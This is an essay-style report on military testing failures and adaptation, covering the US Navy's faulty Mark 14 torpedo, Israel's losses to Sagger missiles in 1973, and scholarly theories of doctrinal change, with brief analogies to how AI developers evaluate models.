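A history published by the Naval Submarine League attributes much of the lack of testing to cost. The Navy developed the weapon during the Depression, when one torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine. The Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* explains that for practice, crews fitted a water-filled head, which emptied at the end of the run so that the torpedo floated and they could recover it. They also set it to pass beneath the target ship to avoid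 damage. Cox (2017), in *H-008-3*, adds that an upward-facing camera replaced the magnetic sensor. If the torpedo went under the ship, the Navy counted the test as a success.

*A New Perspective*, in The Submarine Review, describes two live trials of the exploder in 1926, both against an old submarine. One torpedo ran underneath the submarine without exploding, and the other sank it. According to Cox, the Navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war. The Naval Submarine League thinks American crews probably fired more live torpedoes in December 1941 than the Navy had in its entire previous history.

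### Three faults, each hiding the next

American torpedoes began failing as soon as the United States entered the war. On 24 December 1941, the submarine *Sargo* fired twelve torpedoes at four targets, the last four from a textbook position, and none hit. Its captain switched off the magnetic part of his exploders and got into considerable trouble for it. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was in charge of weapons, at first blamed the captains because the torpedoes had done well in peacetime tests. Some captains lost their commands. They could not easily prove the bureau wrong, because from a submarine, a torpedo that passes too deep looks much like one that was aimed badly.

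The first fault discovered was that the torpedoes ran too deep. Tests at the Navy's torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island, had suggested an error of four feet in October 1941, but the station did not tell the submarine commands. It repeated the tests early in 1942 with the same result. In late April the bureau informed the whole submarine force and blamed the warheads, which were heavier than the practice heads. The extra weight did contribute, but it explained less than half of the error.

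Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had just taken over the submarines in the south-west Pacific, decided to measure for himself how deep the torpedoes ran. In June 1942 his men hung a large fishing net across a bay at Albany in Western Australia. According to HistoryNet, they filled a practice head with calcium chloride solution until it weighed exactly as much as a warhead. The submarine *Skipjack* then fired three torpedoes through the net. Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss* reports that two torpedoes set for 10 feet cut the net at 25 and 18 feet, and one set for zero cut it at 11. The bureau questioned the procedure and tested again only after Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened. In August it accepted that the torpedoes ran about ten feet too deep.

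Newport had missed most of this error because its depth recorder had almost the same error as the torpedo. The torpedo's depth mechanism measured water pressure at an opening in the torpedo's skin. Water flowing past that part of a moving torpedo exerts less pressure than still water at the same depth, so the mechanism registered too shallow a depth and steered the torpedo down. Newport's recorder also measured pressure, at a point in the test head where the flow reduced it by almost the same amount. When the torpedo ran ten feet too deep, the recorder therefore showed the depth that the crew had set. In a tank of still water, the recorder was accurate. The torpedo's error also grew with the square of its speed, so it was nearly twice as large at the Mark 14's 46 knots as at 33 knots. The net avoided the recorder's error because it measured depth without using pressure.

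Correcting the torpedoes' depth exposed faults in the magnetic exploder. Until then, a torpedo's failure to explode could be blamed on its passing too far below the ship, and Lockwood himself believed this explanation. Once the torpedoes ran at the right depth, captains reported many more duds and premature explosions. On 9 April 1943 the submarine *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven exploded early, and the attack only slightly damaged one ship.

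The exploder responded to changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field, and how a ship disturbs that field depends on the ship's location. At Newport, Rhode Island, the earth's field slopes into the ground at about 60 degrees, while near the magnetic equator it lies almost flat. A device that worked at Newport could therefore fail in the tropical Pacific. The British and German navies had run into the same problem with similar devices and given them up fairly quickly. The bureau first denied that there was a problem and then issued complicated settings for different latitudes.

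Nearly all the captains who suspected the exploder asked to switch it off, and their superiors refused. Cox reports that some switched it off anyway, then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had needed so many torpedoes. The ban thus made the patrol reports, already a poor guide to the weapon, even less accurate. Lockwood, who by then commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, had better evidence from decoded Japanese messages that mentioned premature explosions. On 24 June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, the fleet's commander, ordered the magnetic feature switched off. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had helped to invent it and now commanded the submarines based in Australia, kept it in use until December.

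The bureau had some reason for its reluctance, because the magnetic exploder probably did sink a good many ships. The Submarine Review also defends the bureau by citing manuals that describe much improved magnetic exploders by 1944 and 1945. These improvements show that the idea was sound and that the bureau could learn, but they do not excuse its slowness in 1942.

With the magnetic feature off, the torpedoes relied on the contact exploder, and a third fault appeared. In July 1943 Lieutenant Commander Lawrence Daspit of the *Tinosa* found a large Japanese tanker sailing without an escort. An account quoted by the blogger coolbert (2008) says his first shots stopped the ship and he then fired nine more torpedoes at it, all of them duds. Because the ship could not move, bad aim could not explain these failures. Defense Media Network counts eleven duds in all.

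In August Lockwood had torpedoes fired at a cliff in Hawaii, and his men took apart one that had failed to explode. The Navy had taken the contact mechanism from slower torpedoes, where it worked well at 33.5 knots. At 46.3 knots, a head-on collision produced almost twice the force, which bent the pins that guided the firing mechanism, so it could miss the caps that set off the warhead. A glancing blow was gentler and often worked, so captains who aimed well were more likely to have their torpedoes fail.

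In a simple repair, workshops at Pearl Harbor made the moving block from a light aluminium alloy, which reduced the force on the pins. This time the bureau also responded promptly, but the fleet had already designed its own solutions. According to HistoryNet, American submarines lacked good torpedoes for 22 months, from December 1941 to October 1943. *Damn the torpedoes* (2017), a study from Montana State University, also dates the solution to October 1943, while Cox calls the weapon very reliable only from early 1944. The torpedo stayed in service until 1980.

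### What made the checks convincing

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 008* ranks the bureau's conduct among the worst attempts to shift blame in the Navy's history. The Naval Submarine League is somewhat milder, faulting the bureau for refusing to check but allowing that each fault made the next one hard to see. It also blames the isolation of the Newport station, which had a monopoly on American torpedoes from 1923 and kept the exploder so secret that some of the crews who used it did not fully know how it worked. Germany's torpedoes had almost the same three faults, so the problem was not unique to one American office. Japan tested its torpedoes extensively against real ships, and they were reliable.

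British bomber crews reported successes that had not happened, while American submarine captains reported failures that were real. Neither set of reports could establish what was going wrong, because the crews could not see where they were and the captains could not see why their torpedoes had missed. The photographs and the fishing net could, because they were not subject to the errors they were used to check. An AI developer that uses one model to grade another has a similar problem if both models tend to make the same mistakes.

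Fixing one fault in the torpedo exposed others. After the Navy corrected the depth, it recorded more duds and premature explosions, and someone who looked only at those totals might have concluded that the repair had made the torpedo worse. Similarly, a developer who fixes one weakness in a model or a test may see more failures of another kind, because the model now gets far enough for them to appear. Testing each part separately would not have helped Newport much, since the contact exploder worked in slower torpedoes and the depth recorder worked in still water. Testing them together required firing a live torpedo at full speed into something solid.

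Such trials would have been cheap compared with the torpedoes already fired. By the time of the net test, the Pacific submarines had used more than 800, a year's production worth about $8 million, and had achieved very little with them.

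## 1973 to 2026: armies surprised by new weapons, and how fast they recovered

The US Navy needed 22 months to repair its torpedo. In October 1973, Israeli tank crews worked out within days how to counter a new missile, while fighting under a doctrine that had just failed. The Israeli officer Meir Finkel cites their recovery and similar cases to argue that armies should prepare to recover from surprises and rely less on predicting them.

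### An army built around tanks and aircraft

In June 1967 Israel defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days. Its air force destroyed 304 Egyptian aircraft on the ground, and tank brigades with little or no infantry then raced across the Sinai desert to the Suez Canal. *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, Gawrych's study for the US Army, traces how this victory shaped Israel's plans for the next war. By 1973 the air force received more than half of the defence budget. The army converted some of its infantry brigades to armour, neglected its artillery and relied on aircraft instead.

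Israel's tank doctrine came from General Yisrael Tal, who led the Armored Corps for seven years. Most armies sent tanks into battle with infantry, artillery and engineers. According to Rabinovich's *Facing Apocalypse*, Tal thought that tanks in open desert could charge alone, because enemy soldiers with short-range anti-tank weapons would have nowhere to hide and the shock of the charge would scatter the defenders. His doctrine assumed that infantry could hurt a tank only at close range and would not stand their ground, which had largely been true in 1967.

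Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, knew that his forces could not beat Israel's in a mobile war. In 1971 he told his commanders to plan only what they could manage, which was to cross the canal and hold "even ten centimeters" of Sinai. He expected that to be enough to restart diplomacy. Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles could cover about 20 kilometres beyond the canal, so the planners limited the first advance to 12 to 15 kilometres. Within that strip, infantry armed with rocket launchers and Saggers would wait for the Israeli tanks. The Sagger was a Soviet missile steered by joystick through a trailing wire, and its operator could lie in the sand a mile or more from his target. Rabinovich counts 800 anti-tank weapons in each of the five Egyptian divisions that crossed.

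### What Israel knew beforehand

None of these weapons was a secret. Israeli pilots had faced Soviet anti-aircraft missiles in 1967 and in later skirmishes, and had suffered worrying losses. American troops in Vietnam encountered the Sagger in 1972, and Israel received the details. According to Rabinovich, the Armored Corps appointed a team to work out tactics against it but did not tell the rest of the corps that the weapon existed. He blames contempt for the Arab armies. Similarly, the US Navy's torpedo station had measured a torpedo fault in 1941 but did not warn the submarine commands.

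Israeli planners also thought Egyptian engineers would need at least 24 hours to get tanks through the high sand wall on the Israeli bank. The Egyptians had found that high-pressure water pumps could cut a gap in two hours. They used the pumps in training exercises, but the Israelis apparently missed their significance.

Israel did have a plan against the anti-aircraft missiles. It depended on the 48 hours' warning of any attack that military intelligence had promised. Major General Benny Peled, the air force commander, told his superiors in 1973 that he would need 36 hours to prepare, up to two days to destroy the batteries on the Egyptian front and another day for those on the Syrian front. While attacking the batteries, his aircraft could not support the army. He added that the plans "aren't worth the paper they're written on" without permission to strike first.

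By Peled's figures, even the promised warning would have been too short. If the government had approved a strike at once, the air force would have attacked 12 hours before the Arab assault and might have stayed busy until 60 hours after it. The reserves needed 48 to 72 hours to mobilise, so the last of them might have arrived a day into the war. Until then, a small regular army would have had to hold both fronts with little or no air support, although Israel's plans for meeting a surprise attack relied on that support. The generals treated this gap as an unlikely worst case. AI safety frameworks also depend on warnings coming early enough for people to act before the danger arrives.

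### Three days of losses

Egypt and Syria attacked on the afternoon of 6 October 1973. Israel had fewer than 300 tanks in Sinai. The CIA estimated in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) that about half were out of action within 36 hours, while Gawrych estimates that about 100 were left by the end of the second morning. Estimates vary partly because mechanics soon returned many damaged tanks to service. Crews who had never heard of the Sagger missile saw tanks explode around them and could not tell where the fire was coming from.

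The missiles were one cause of Israel's losses, and another was its attempts to rescue the garrisons in a chain of small forts along the canal. The high command did not order a general evacuation until the Egyptians had surrounded the forts. Tanks kept driving toward them without infantry, through ground where the Egyptians were waiting. Gawrych attributes most of the losses of the first two days to these rescue attempts.

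On 8 October Major General Avraham Adan counterattacked with a reserve division of 183 tanks and only four artillery guns. Confused orders split his force, and a single battalion of about 25 tanks made the first assault towards the canal. It lost 18 within minutes. Another battalion charged that afternoon and also lost 18. By evening the division had about 100 working tanks. Adan later wrote that "we were prisoners of our own doctrine", which required Israeli forces to attack as fast as possible and carry the war into enemy territory.

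Israel had lost 44 planes by the evening of 8 October. The CIA nevertheless found that Israel lost aircraft at a lower rate in 1973 than in 1967, when the Arab states had only rudimentary air defences. The missiles mainly disrupted attacks, because pilots who had to dodge them released their bombs from safer distances and often missed. Counting only the aircraft shot down would therefore have badly underrated the Egyptian defences.

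### How the crews answered the Sagger

The Sagger flew slowly, with a red flare on its tail, and its operator had to guide it all the way to the target. Israeli crews began shouting "missile" over the radio when they saw the flare. Every tank in the unit then started moving, which raised dust and made the tanks harder to hit. They also fired towards the launch point to make the operator flinch. Rabinovich reports that different units invented this drill independently.

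Crews also tried firing at places where an operator might be hiding, but this wasted ammunition. The CIA concluded that tanks and infantry got the best results when they worked together, with the infantry dealing with the missile teams and the tanks protecting the infantry. Most armies had fought this way all along, but Israel had stopped doing so because of its success in 1967.

Senior commanders changed more slowly. Early on 9 October, Lieutenant General David Elazar, the chief of staff, told his generals in Sinai to stop attacking and save their strength. General Ariel Sharon attacked anyway and lost about 50 tanks that day for almost no gain. On 10 October, Elazar put a more experienced general in charge of the front.

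Egypt then gave up the conditions that had made its plan work. Syria was losing and begged for help, so Sadat ordered an advance towards the mountain passes, beyond the cover of his missiles. His chief of staff and both field army commanders objected. On 14 October Egyptian tanks attacked across open ground against Israeli troops waiting in defensive positions. Gawrych counts about 250 Egyptian tanks lost that day, more than in the whole war up to then, while the CIA gives 200. Israel began crossing the canal the next night.

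The air force recovered more slowly than the tank crews, because a crew could try a new drill the same afternoon but no pilot could improvise a way to defeat dozens of linked missile batteries. According to Rabinovich, the air force could not give the troops close support until almost the end of the war. Modern War Institute's *Reconstitution Under Fire* credits the recovery to both the pilots, who learned to reduce the danger, and the ground forces, who broke up the missile network after they crossed the canal.

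The Sagger missile's reputation is somewhat exaggerated. The CIA found that enemy tanks had hit at least 75% of the Israeli tanks destroyed in the war. That figure covers both fronts and all three weeks, and it leaves out tanks that the Israelis repaired, so missiles may still have done much of the damage near the canal in the first days. Still, it shows that an army would have been wrong to conclude from those days that tanks were obsolete.

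### Finkel's case for flexibility

Finkel (2011), in *On Flexibility*, asks how armies can cope with weapons and methods they did not expect. He rejects the usual answer of collecting more intelligence and trying harder to predict the next battlefield. According to Israel Defense's *On Flexibility / Meir Finkel*, he argues that long efforts to do this have generally failed and can even make surprise more likely. An army that trusts its forecast tends to build its forces around that forecast, as Israel did with the promise of 48 hours' warning.

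Finkel recommends four kinds of preparation, which he restated in a later article:

- Doctrine should give a balanced view of all forms of war, and senior officers should encourage juniors to challenge it.
- Units should combine different arms, have more than one way to do each important task, and use equipment that they can modify.
- Junior commanders should be free to act on their own judgement, and their superiors should back them when they do.
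- Lessons should travel quickly through the whole force during the fighting.

He assumes an army will have to invent the last 30% of its doctrine in the field. The number is a rule of thumb that he doesn't support with measurements.

Finkel draws on seven historical cases, which Marcus (2014) describes in a review also titled *On Flexibility*. Four are successes, including the German army's response to the Soviet T-34 tank and the Israeli response to anti-tank missiles. The three failures are the British army's slow recovery from its first defeats by German armour, the French collapse in 1940 and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Finkel grades each recovery. In the best, the army overcomes the surprise and finds a counter-move of its own. In the second grade it neutralises the damage, and in the third it only reduces it. An army that cannot reduce the damage has failed.

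### How well 1973 fits the theory

Israel lacked much of what Finkel recommends. Its doctrine was lopsided, and its tank units had too little infantry and artillery to deal with the missile teams. Lessons also seem to have circulated poorly. The corps never passed on its warning about the Sagger, and several units had to invent the same drill separately. The army's main strength was the initiative of its junior commanders. Marcus notes that they adapted fairly rapidly even though they lacked the variety of weapons emphasized in the theory.

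This supports Finkel on decentralised command, but how much his other three conditions matter remains uncertain. An army can apparently recover without them, though with heavy losses. Freedom to act also had drawbacks, since Sharon used it to make the attacks that Elazar had forbidden. Standard routines helped too. According to the CIA, they allowed reservists to form crews with strangers and fight as well as before. Finkel's emphasis on questioning doctrine could easily lead readers to overlook this benefit.

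Clever tactics would have achieved little without replacement troops and equipment. Israel called up more than 300,000 reservists within 72 hours, and its recovery teams went forward at night to drag damaged tanks back for repair. The United States delivered more than 22,000 tons of supplies by air, including ammunition, though most of the tanks it sent arrived too late to matter. The Modern War Institute concludes that no single tactical innovation explains the recovery. The Egyptian advance of 14 October, which Israel did not control, also contributed.

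The evidence on prediction is more mixed than Finkel's argument suggests. Doran argues in *Hidden Calculation Behind Yom Kippur War* that Israel's leaders would have underestimated the attack even if they had known it was coming. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) argues that a warning has to include how the enemy means to fight as well as when. Israel already had much of that information and did not use it. But an Egyptian informant warned Israel the night before the attack, and Rabinovich thinks the few hours' notice may have saved the Golan Heights in the north by bringing the reserves there sooner.

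### Moving lessons faster, from Lebanon to Ukraine

After the war Israel bought more self-propelled artillery and better armoured carriers for its infantry, and paid more attention to using them together with tanks. The US Army also studied the war closely. General DePuy drew on it in his unpopular 1976 manual to stress how lethal the battlefield had become.

Israel later built the system for spreading lessons that it had lacked in 1973. Its ground forces first tried to process lessons while still fighting around the time of the 2006 Lebanon war, and expanded the effort in Gaza in 2008 and 2009. Brigades and divisions now have learning officers. When an operation begins, a central office collects reports of new enemy weapons and methods and aims to send solutions back to the units within 24 hours. In exercises, planners introduce unfamiliar weapons that the division has to identify and counter.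 Finkel, who helped develop the army's doctrine, admits that training in this system has been uneven, and he does not report how often the solutions worked.

Adapting quickly at the front helps little if a solution needs new equipment that only a ministry can buy. *Adaptation Under Fire* (2020), by David Barno and Nora Bensahel, examines how American forces changed during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to a review in Diplomatic Courier, it finds that soldiers and junior officers adapted best and that change slowed at each level above them. Many senior Pentagon leaders stayed focused on long-term programmes or the next war while units waited for equipment they needed at once. The reviewer adds that politics contributed to the delay, since for years the government did not want to admit that it faced an insurgency in Iraq.

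Israel underrated a missile that it already knew about, but the war in Ukraine, which Russia invaded in 2022, has exposed the opposite error. Officials, manufacturers and analysts had widely described hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, as revolutionary before any had been used in war. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* reports that only Russia has used them in combat and that they have hardly proved decisive. Ukrainian forces have intercepted many of them, and the rest have done little more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles. The article recommends independent reviews of such claims, funding in stages, and freedom for local units to experiment and adapt.

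## 1984 to 2026: what scholars found speeds or blocks a change of doctrine

Israeli tank crews changed their tactics within days in 1973, while the French army loosened its rules only slightly over much of the 1930s. Since the 1980s political scientists have tried to explain such differences, mostly by comparing how armed forces prepared for their next war. They disagree about who starts a change of doctrine, and some draw opposite conclusions from the same army.

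### Why armed forces tend to stay as they are

Much of this research starts from a theory about large organisations, which Suzanne Nielsen, an American officer and political scientist, sets out in *An Army Transformed* (Strategic Studies Institute, 2010). An organisation needs standard procedures to coordinate thousands of people, and those procedures are hard to change once everyone depends on them. Its leaders also have a personal stake in keeping the existing methods because they were promoted under them. Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow, whom Nielsen cites, therefore expect an organisation to do tomorrow roughly what it does today.

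Armed forces have further reasons for caution. Generals depend on politicians for money and cannot fully set their own goals. Peacetime offers no real test, so an officer who defends a proven weapon may simply be weighing the risk that an untried one will get people killed.

But this theory predicts less change than some armies have made. Gallo (2018), in *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime*, counts five changes of doctrine in the US Army between 1945 and 2001, only one of them in wartime. He thinks two of them, both about irregular warfare, had little effect in practice. The other three redefined how the Army meant to fight.

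### Posen: politicians who fear a war

Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) compares Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. He expects armed forces to stagnate if politicians leave them alone. When political leaders see a threat to their country, they look more closely at its forces and press them to change. The leaders get the military knowledge they need for this from "mavericks", officers with unconventional ideas who are willing to work with civilians.

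Posen's examples of successful change are German armoured warfare and Fighter Command, the part of the RAF that defended Britain in 1940. His example of stagnation is the French army's doctrine of methodical battle. He tests two explanations against these cases, one based on the habits and interests of military organisations and one based on the balance of power between states, and finds the second more useful.

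The US Army is the main evidence against him. Gallo concludes from the histories of the Army and the Marine Corps that civilian intervention is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change of doctrine. Nielsen reaches a similar view of the Army's recovery after Vietnam. Politicians decided the budget and whether to keep conscription, but officers designed the reforms. They worked largely through the Training and Doctrine Command, which had authority over manuals, training, unit design and equipment plans. Nielsen thinks this broad authority was essential, because a new manual achieves little if soldiers still train for the old one.

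Like Posen, Gallo traces changes of doctrine to threats from abroad, but he finds that officers can respond to a threat without politicians pushing them.

### Rosen: promotion in peacetime, measurement in war

Stephen Rosen argues in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that senior officers play the leading part in changing doctrine. His successful American cases from peacetime are amphibious landings, aircraft carriers and the use of helicopters to move troops in battle. In each, respected officers developed what he calls a new theory of victory, an account of how the force would win a future war. They then created career paths for younger officers who specialised in it. Such a path lets talented specialists keep working on the new method and still be promoted, eventually to posts where they can protect it.

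This process is slow. By Nielsen's dates, amphibious warfare took from 1905 to 1940, carrier aviation from 1918 to 1943 and the helicopter from 1944 to 1965. An armed force that waits for a clear threat before starting may therefore be decades late. All three of these peacetime successes are American, and other governments may not be able to fund a new branch fairly steadily for two or three decades.

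War removes some of these obstacles, because commanders can try a method and see what happens, and casualties bring younger officers into command. It also makes success hard to measure. Haelig (2017), in *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, explains that planners cannot tell whether a new method is succeeding unless they understand the strategic goal it is meant to serve. A force usually judges its effectiveness by a measure that suits its existing method. Bomber Command, for example, used the weight of bombs it dropped until the Butt Report showed where its aircraft had actually been.

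Rosen's account fits Bomber Command well but the Israeli tank crews less well, because in 1973 the crews could see their tanks burning and needed no new measure. A new measure probably matters most when the people fighting cannot see their results.

Haelig points out that after 2001 the United States was almost constantly at war, but mainly against irregular fighters, while it designed many of its most expensive weapons for a war with a major power. By his count, 1,752 American officers died in the main operations in Afghanistan and Iraq up to December 2014, too few to bring the rapid turnover that Rosen associates with wartime change. The military also learned little from these wars about how its new weapons would perform against a major power. An AI developer can similarly collect years of reassuring experience from tasks much easier than those it plans to give its next model.

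### Kier's case against Posen

Kier thinks an army's culture limits the choices its officers can imagine. In her chapter of *The Culture of National Security* (1996), she uses France to argue directly against Posen's theory.

In Posen's account, France was weaker than Germany and needed British help, so it chose a defensive doctrine to avoid looking aggressive to the British. Kier's strongest reply is that French war plans became defensive in 1929, before Hitler took power and Germany began to rearm. For most of the 1920s, the plans had been to invade Germany and cut it in two.

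Kier also points out that France's weakness could justify either an offensive or a defensive doctrine. In the 1920s, officials argued that France had to strike quickly because Germany would win a long war. In the 1930s, they argued that France had to hold out at first because only a long war would give its allies time to help. Kier finds no evidence that British disapproval affected the decision. France had angered Britain by occupying the Ruhr, and its war plans deliberately drew the Germans into Belgium, where they would threaten Britain too.

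In her view, the First World War does not explain the decision either. French generals argued for most of the 1920s over whether to build fortifications as a base for attack or as a continuous barrier. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, who had led the Allied armies to victory in 1918, warned that a "Wall of China" would lead to defeat. The advocates of the barrier eventually won.

Kier's own explanation begins with domestic politics. The French government shortened military service, and the army repeatedly gave this as its reason for adopting a defensive doctrine. Officers did not believe that short-service conscripts could carry out an offensive. Kier treats this belief as part of the army's culture, so officers with a different culture might have drawn a different conclusion from the same change.

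She also questions the idea that armed forces choose doctrines to increase their funding. In 1936 General Maurice Gamelin, the chief of the French general staff, asked for nine billion francs. The left-wing government thought this was too little and added five billion.

### What de Gaulle's failure shows about civilian help

In 1936 Charles de Gaulle, then a middle-ranking officer, asked the politician Paul Reynaud to support his plan for an offensive armoured force. This closely matched the alliance between a maverick and a civilian that Posen describes, but it backfired. The appeal scandalised nearly all his fellow officers, and the next year the high command removed him from the promotion list. Kier concludes that civilian intervention was probably the surest way to prevent change in 1930s France.

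The episode also fits Rosen's theory, since de Gaulle lacked the seniority to create careers for officers who agreed with him and damaged his own career by trying. But it is a weak test of Posen's theory, because Reynaud could make speeches in parliament but could not give the army orders, and French governments normally left doctrine to the generals. Germany's advocates of armoured warfare, by contrast, had Hitler's support. The French case may show only that one politician without power over the army is not enough to change doctrine.

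Porch makes the most serious objection to Kier. If the French doctrine was adequate and the army carried it out badly, her theory explains the doctrine but not the defeat. Another difficulty is that culture can help change as well as block it. The interwar German army's habit of honest self-criticism, which Nielsen cites from Murray, was part of its culture and helped it to change. A scholar who already knows the outcome can easily find something in an army's culture to explain it. Kier partly avoids this problem by relying on the reasons French officers gave at the time.

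In *Military Misfortunes* (1990), Eliot Cohen and John Gooch ask why capable armed forces suffer disasters. They distinguish failures to learn from earlier experience, to anticipate what an enemy will do, and to adapt once the fighting begins. The US Navy failed to learn from Britain's experience with German submarines before they sank many ships off the American coast in 1942. Israel failed to anticipate the attack of 1973, and the British failed to adapt at Gallipoli in 1915. The French defeat of 1940 combined all three failures.

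On this view, Kier and Porch could each be right about part of the French collapse. But the categories overlap in practice. Israel's army failed to anticipate how Egypt would use the Sagger missile partly because it had not passed on what it knew about the weapon.

### Rivalry between services

Competition between services for missions and money can also force a change. In Haelig's summary, one service can challenge another more easily than a new branch can challenge the leaders of its own service, because the services have roughly equal influence. Scholars have used this idea to explain many American Cold War weapons, such as the Navy's submarine-launched Polaris missile.

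Andrew Bacevich's study of the Army in the 1950s describes a less encouraging case, in which rivalry with the Air Force helped to produce a rapid change of doctrine but not a good one. The Army redesigned its divisions for an atomic battlefield at a time when nuclear weapons dominated defence planning and the Air Force received much of the money. Each "pentomic" division had five battle groups, which could spread out to survive a nuclear attack. The Army gave up the design in the early 1960s.

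*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes how rivalry can distort judgement. Services that compete for funds have reason to promise a great deal, and programme managers sometimes deliberately misrepresent a project's prospects to get resources. The American forces' "can-do" culture and the common tendency to underestimate how long projects take add to the optimism. Competition may therefore speed up a change while making the evidence for it less reliable.

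### Grissom's complaint and the view from below

In 2006 Adam Grissom surveyed research on military innovation and divided it into four schools, which looked for the source of change in relations between civilians and the military, rivalry between services, rivalry within a service, or culture. He complained that all four mainly examined change led from the top by ministers and generals, and paid little attention to what soldiers invented in the field. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, reviews the research that followed.

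A history based only on official decisions would miss how German forces began using an 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun against tanks. They did so in the Spanish Civil War. An army review in 1937 dismissed the gun for that purpose, but it later became one of the most feared anti-tank weapons of the Second World War.

The schools overlap. Grissom calls Rosen's theory top-down because senior officers begin the change, while Haelig calls it bottom-up because the competition takes place inside a service. They describe different stages of the same process.

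Research on field units grew quickly after Grissom's survey, partly because armies fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan gave scholars unusual access. Theo Farrell found that British units had adapted in Afghanistan, and James Russell studied American units in Iraq. Other scholars soon asked whether whole armies had learned anything. According to Griffin, Sergio Catignani showed that informal networks among British soldiers did not prove that the army as an institution had changed. If units improvise well enough, their headquarters may see less need to change. Nina Kollars studied "gun trucks", supply vehicles that soldiers armed and armoured themselves. She judged such improvisation efficient but insufficient, because it dealt with the immediate danger but did not necessarily lead to permanent change.

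Murray found that commanders impose their prewar picture on a new war. This may be one reason why local solutions don't spread, since such commanders are unlikely to look for answers to problems that the picture leaves out.

Frank Hoffman's *Mars Adapting* (2021) examines how a force turns local discoveries into general practice. He thinks this capacity to learn depends on leadership, culture, and how the force gathers and spreads lessons. His cases are the American submarine force in the Pacific, the US Air Force in Korea, the Army in Vietnam and the Marines in Iraq. His approach joins the top-down and bottom-up research, since a captain may find a fault but usually needs an admiral to correct it throughout the fleet. But scholars usually assess a force's capacity to learn when they already know how well it recovered, so the theory explains past wars better than it predicts which army will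 adapt next.

### Kuo: when innovation does the damage

Most of these theories treat change as the goal and try to explain what prevents it. Rosen looked for clear cases of harmful innovation in the American armed forces and reported finding none. In *Military Magic*, Kendrick Kuo (2022) argues that such cases exist and that scholars have neglected them because they expect innovation to improve performance.

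In Kuo's theory, the danger is greatest when a force's commitments grow while its resources shrink. Its leaders then gamble on a radically new capability and cut older ones to pay for it. In war, the new capability cannot do every job, the enemy exploits the gaps, and units have to relearn the old methods while fighting.

Kuo's main example is the British army's development of armoured warfare between the wars. As Tuck (2023) summarises it, the army created an experimental mechanised force, held inventive exercises and wrote a forward-looking doctrine of rapid movement. But it relied too heavily on tanks and neglected the older practice of combining them with infantry and artillery, which hurt its performance in North Africa in 1941 and 1942. Israel made a similar mistake before 1973, but because of an overwhelming victory rather than a shortage of money. The route to harmful innovation that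 Kuo identified is therefore probably not the only one.

Kuo describes a British army that changed too radically, but Kier describes one that changed too little. In her account, the army led the development of mechanised warfare in the 1920s, then pushed aside the officers who wanted to attack with massed tanks and settled on a defensive doctrine, even though a more ambitious one might have brought it badly needed money. Both accounts could be partly right if the army as a whole stayed cautious while its armoured units developed a narrow doctrine of their own, but Britain would then be weaker evidence for either theory than it first appears.

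Kuo also examines the pentomic division and how the US Navy and Air Force developed strategic bombing before the Korean War. These cases challenge Rosen's claim about American innovation, but three sets of comparisons cannot show how often innovation does harm. It is also hard to know whether a poor army that kept all its old capabilities would have fought any better.

The US Army's reforms after Vietnam show how hard it can be to judge a change of doctrine. Nielsen accepts the criticism that the Army failed to keep its hard-won knowledge of counterinsurgency from Vietnam, which it then lacked in Iraq. She still considers the reforms beneficial because they produced the force that performed so well in the 1991 Gulf War. Such a change can succeed in the next war and leave the force worse prepared for the one after that.

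Tuck points out that Posen warned in 1984 against assuming that innovation is better than stability. Tuck also cites the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who found in his study of failure that people who made fewer changes tended to get better results. They asked "why" more often and tested their ideas more rigorously. Kuo's argument gives AI developers a reason to run an old safety test alongside its replacement for a while, to find out whether the old test still catches anything the new one misses.

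Stott, Pendlebury and Tracey (2025) note in *Organising Military Innovation* that research on organisations has largely left out failure, resistance and "de-adoption", the abandoning of an established practice. They think military history could help fill the gap, but warn that scholars of military innovation often work close to the forces they study. This closeness gives scholars access to archives and officers, but may also give them a reason to please those who grant it. Funders also prefer research that armed forces can use. The published cases may therefore include too many changes that armies are proud of.

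### The main factors compared

Gallo and Haelig both conclude that no single cause explains how armed forces change. Several of the factors below can act at once, and some can either speed up or delay a revision.

| Factor | Effect on the speed of revision | Main evidence | How contested it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from political leaders | Can speed it up if they have real power over the force and allies inside it; can provoke resistance if they do not | Posen's British and German cases; de Gaulle's failed appeal to Reynaud | Highly: Gallo finds it neither necessary nor sufficient, and Kier disputes Posen's account of France |
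| Senior officers who create careers in a new method | Makes change more likely to last, but usually takes decades | Rosen's three peacetime successes | Moderately: all three are American |
| One body in charge of doctrine, training and equipment plans | Speeds up reform by keeping its parts consistent | The US Army's Training and Doctrine Command | Little direct dispute, but the evidence comes mainly from one army |
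| Organisational culture | Slows revision if it limits what officers can imagine; speeds it up if they can admit mistakes | French conscription and the defensive plans of 1929; German self-criticism between the wars | Highly: Porch blames poor execution for 1940, and culture is easy to cite after the event |
| Rivalry between services | Speeds up adoption, but can reward exaggerated promises | Polaris; the pentomic division | Little dispute that it causes change; much more about whether the change is good |
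| Measure of effectiveness | A poor one delays revision by hiding failure; a better one can start it | Bomber Command before and after the Butt Report | Little, though it matters less when failure is obvious |
| Freedom to improvise in the field | Gives the quickest local change, but may reduce pressure for general change | Israeli tank crews in 1973; gun trucks in Iraq | Highly on whether the improvements last |
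| Ways of gathering and spreading lessons | Speed up the move from local solutions to general practice | Hoffman's four American cases; Germany's review of the Polish campaign | Moderately: the capacity to learn is hard to measure before a war |
| Growing commitments with shrinking resources | Speed up radical change, at the risk of losing methods that still work | Kuo's study of British armour | Highly: Kier describes the same army as too cautious |

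## 2017 to 2026: whether training methods survive a jump in capability

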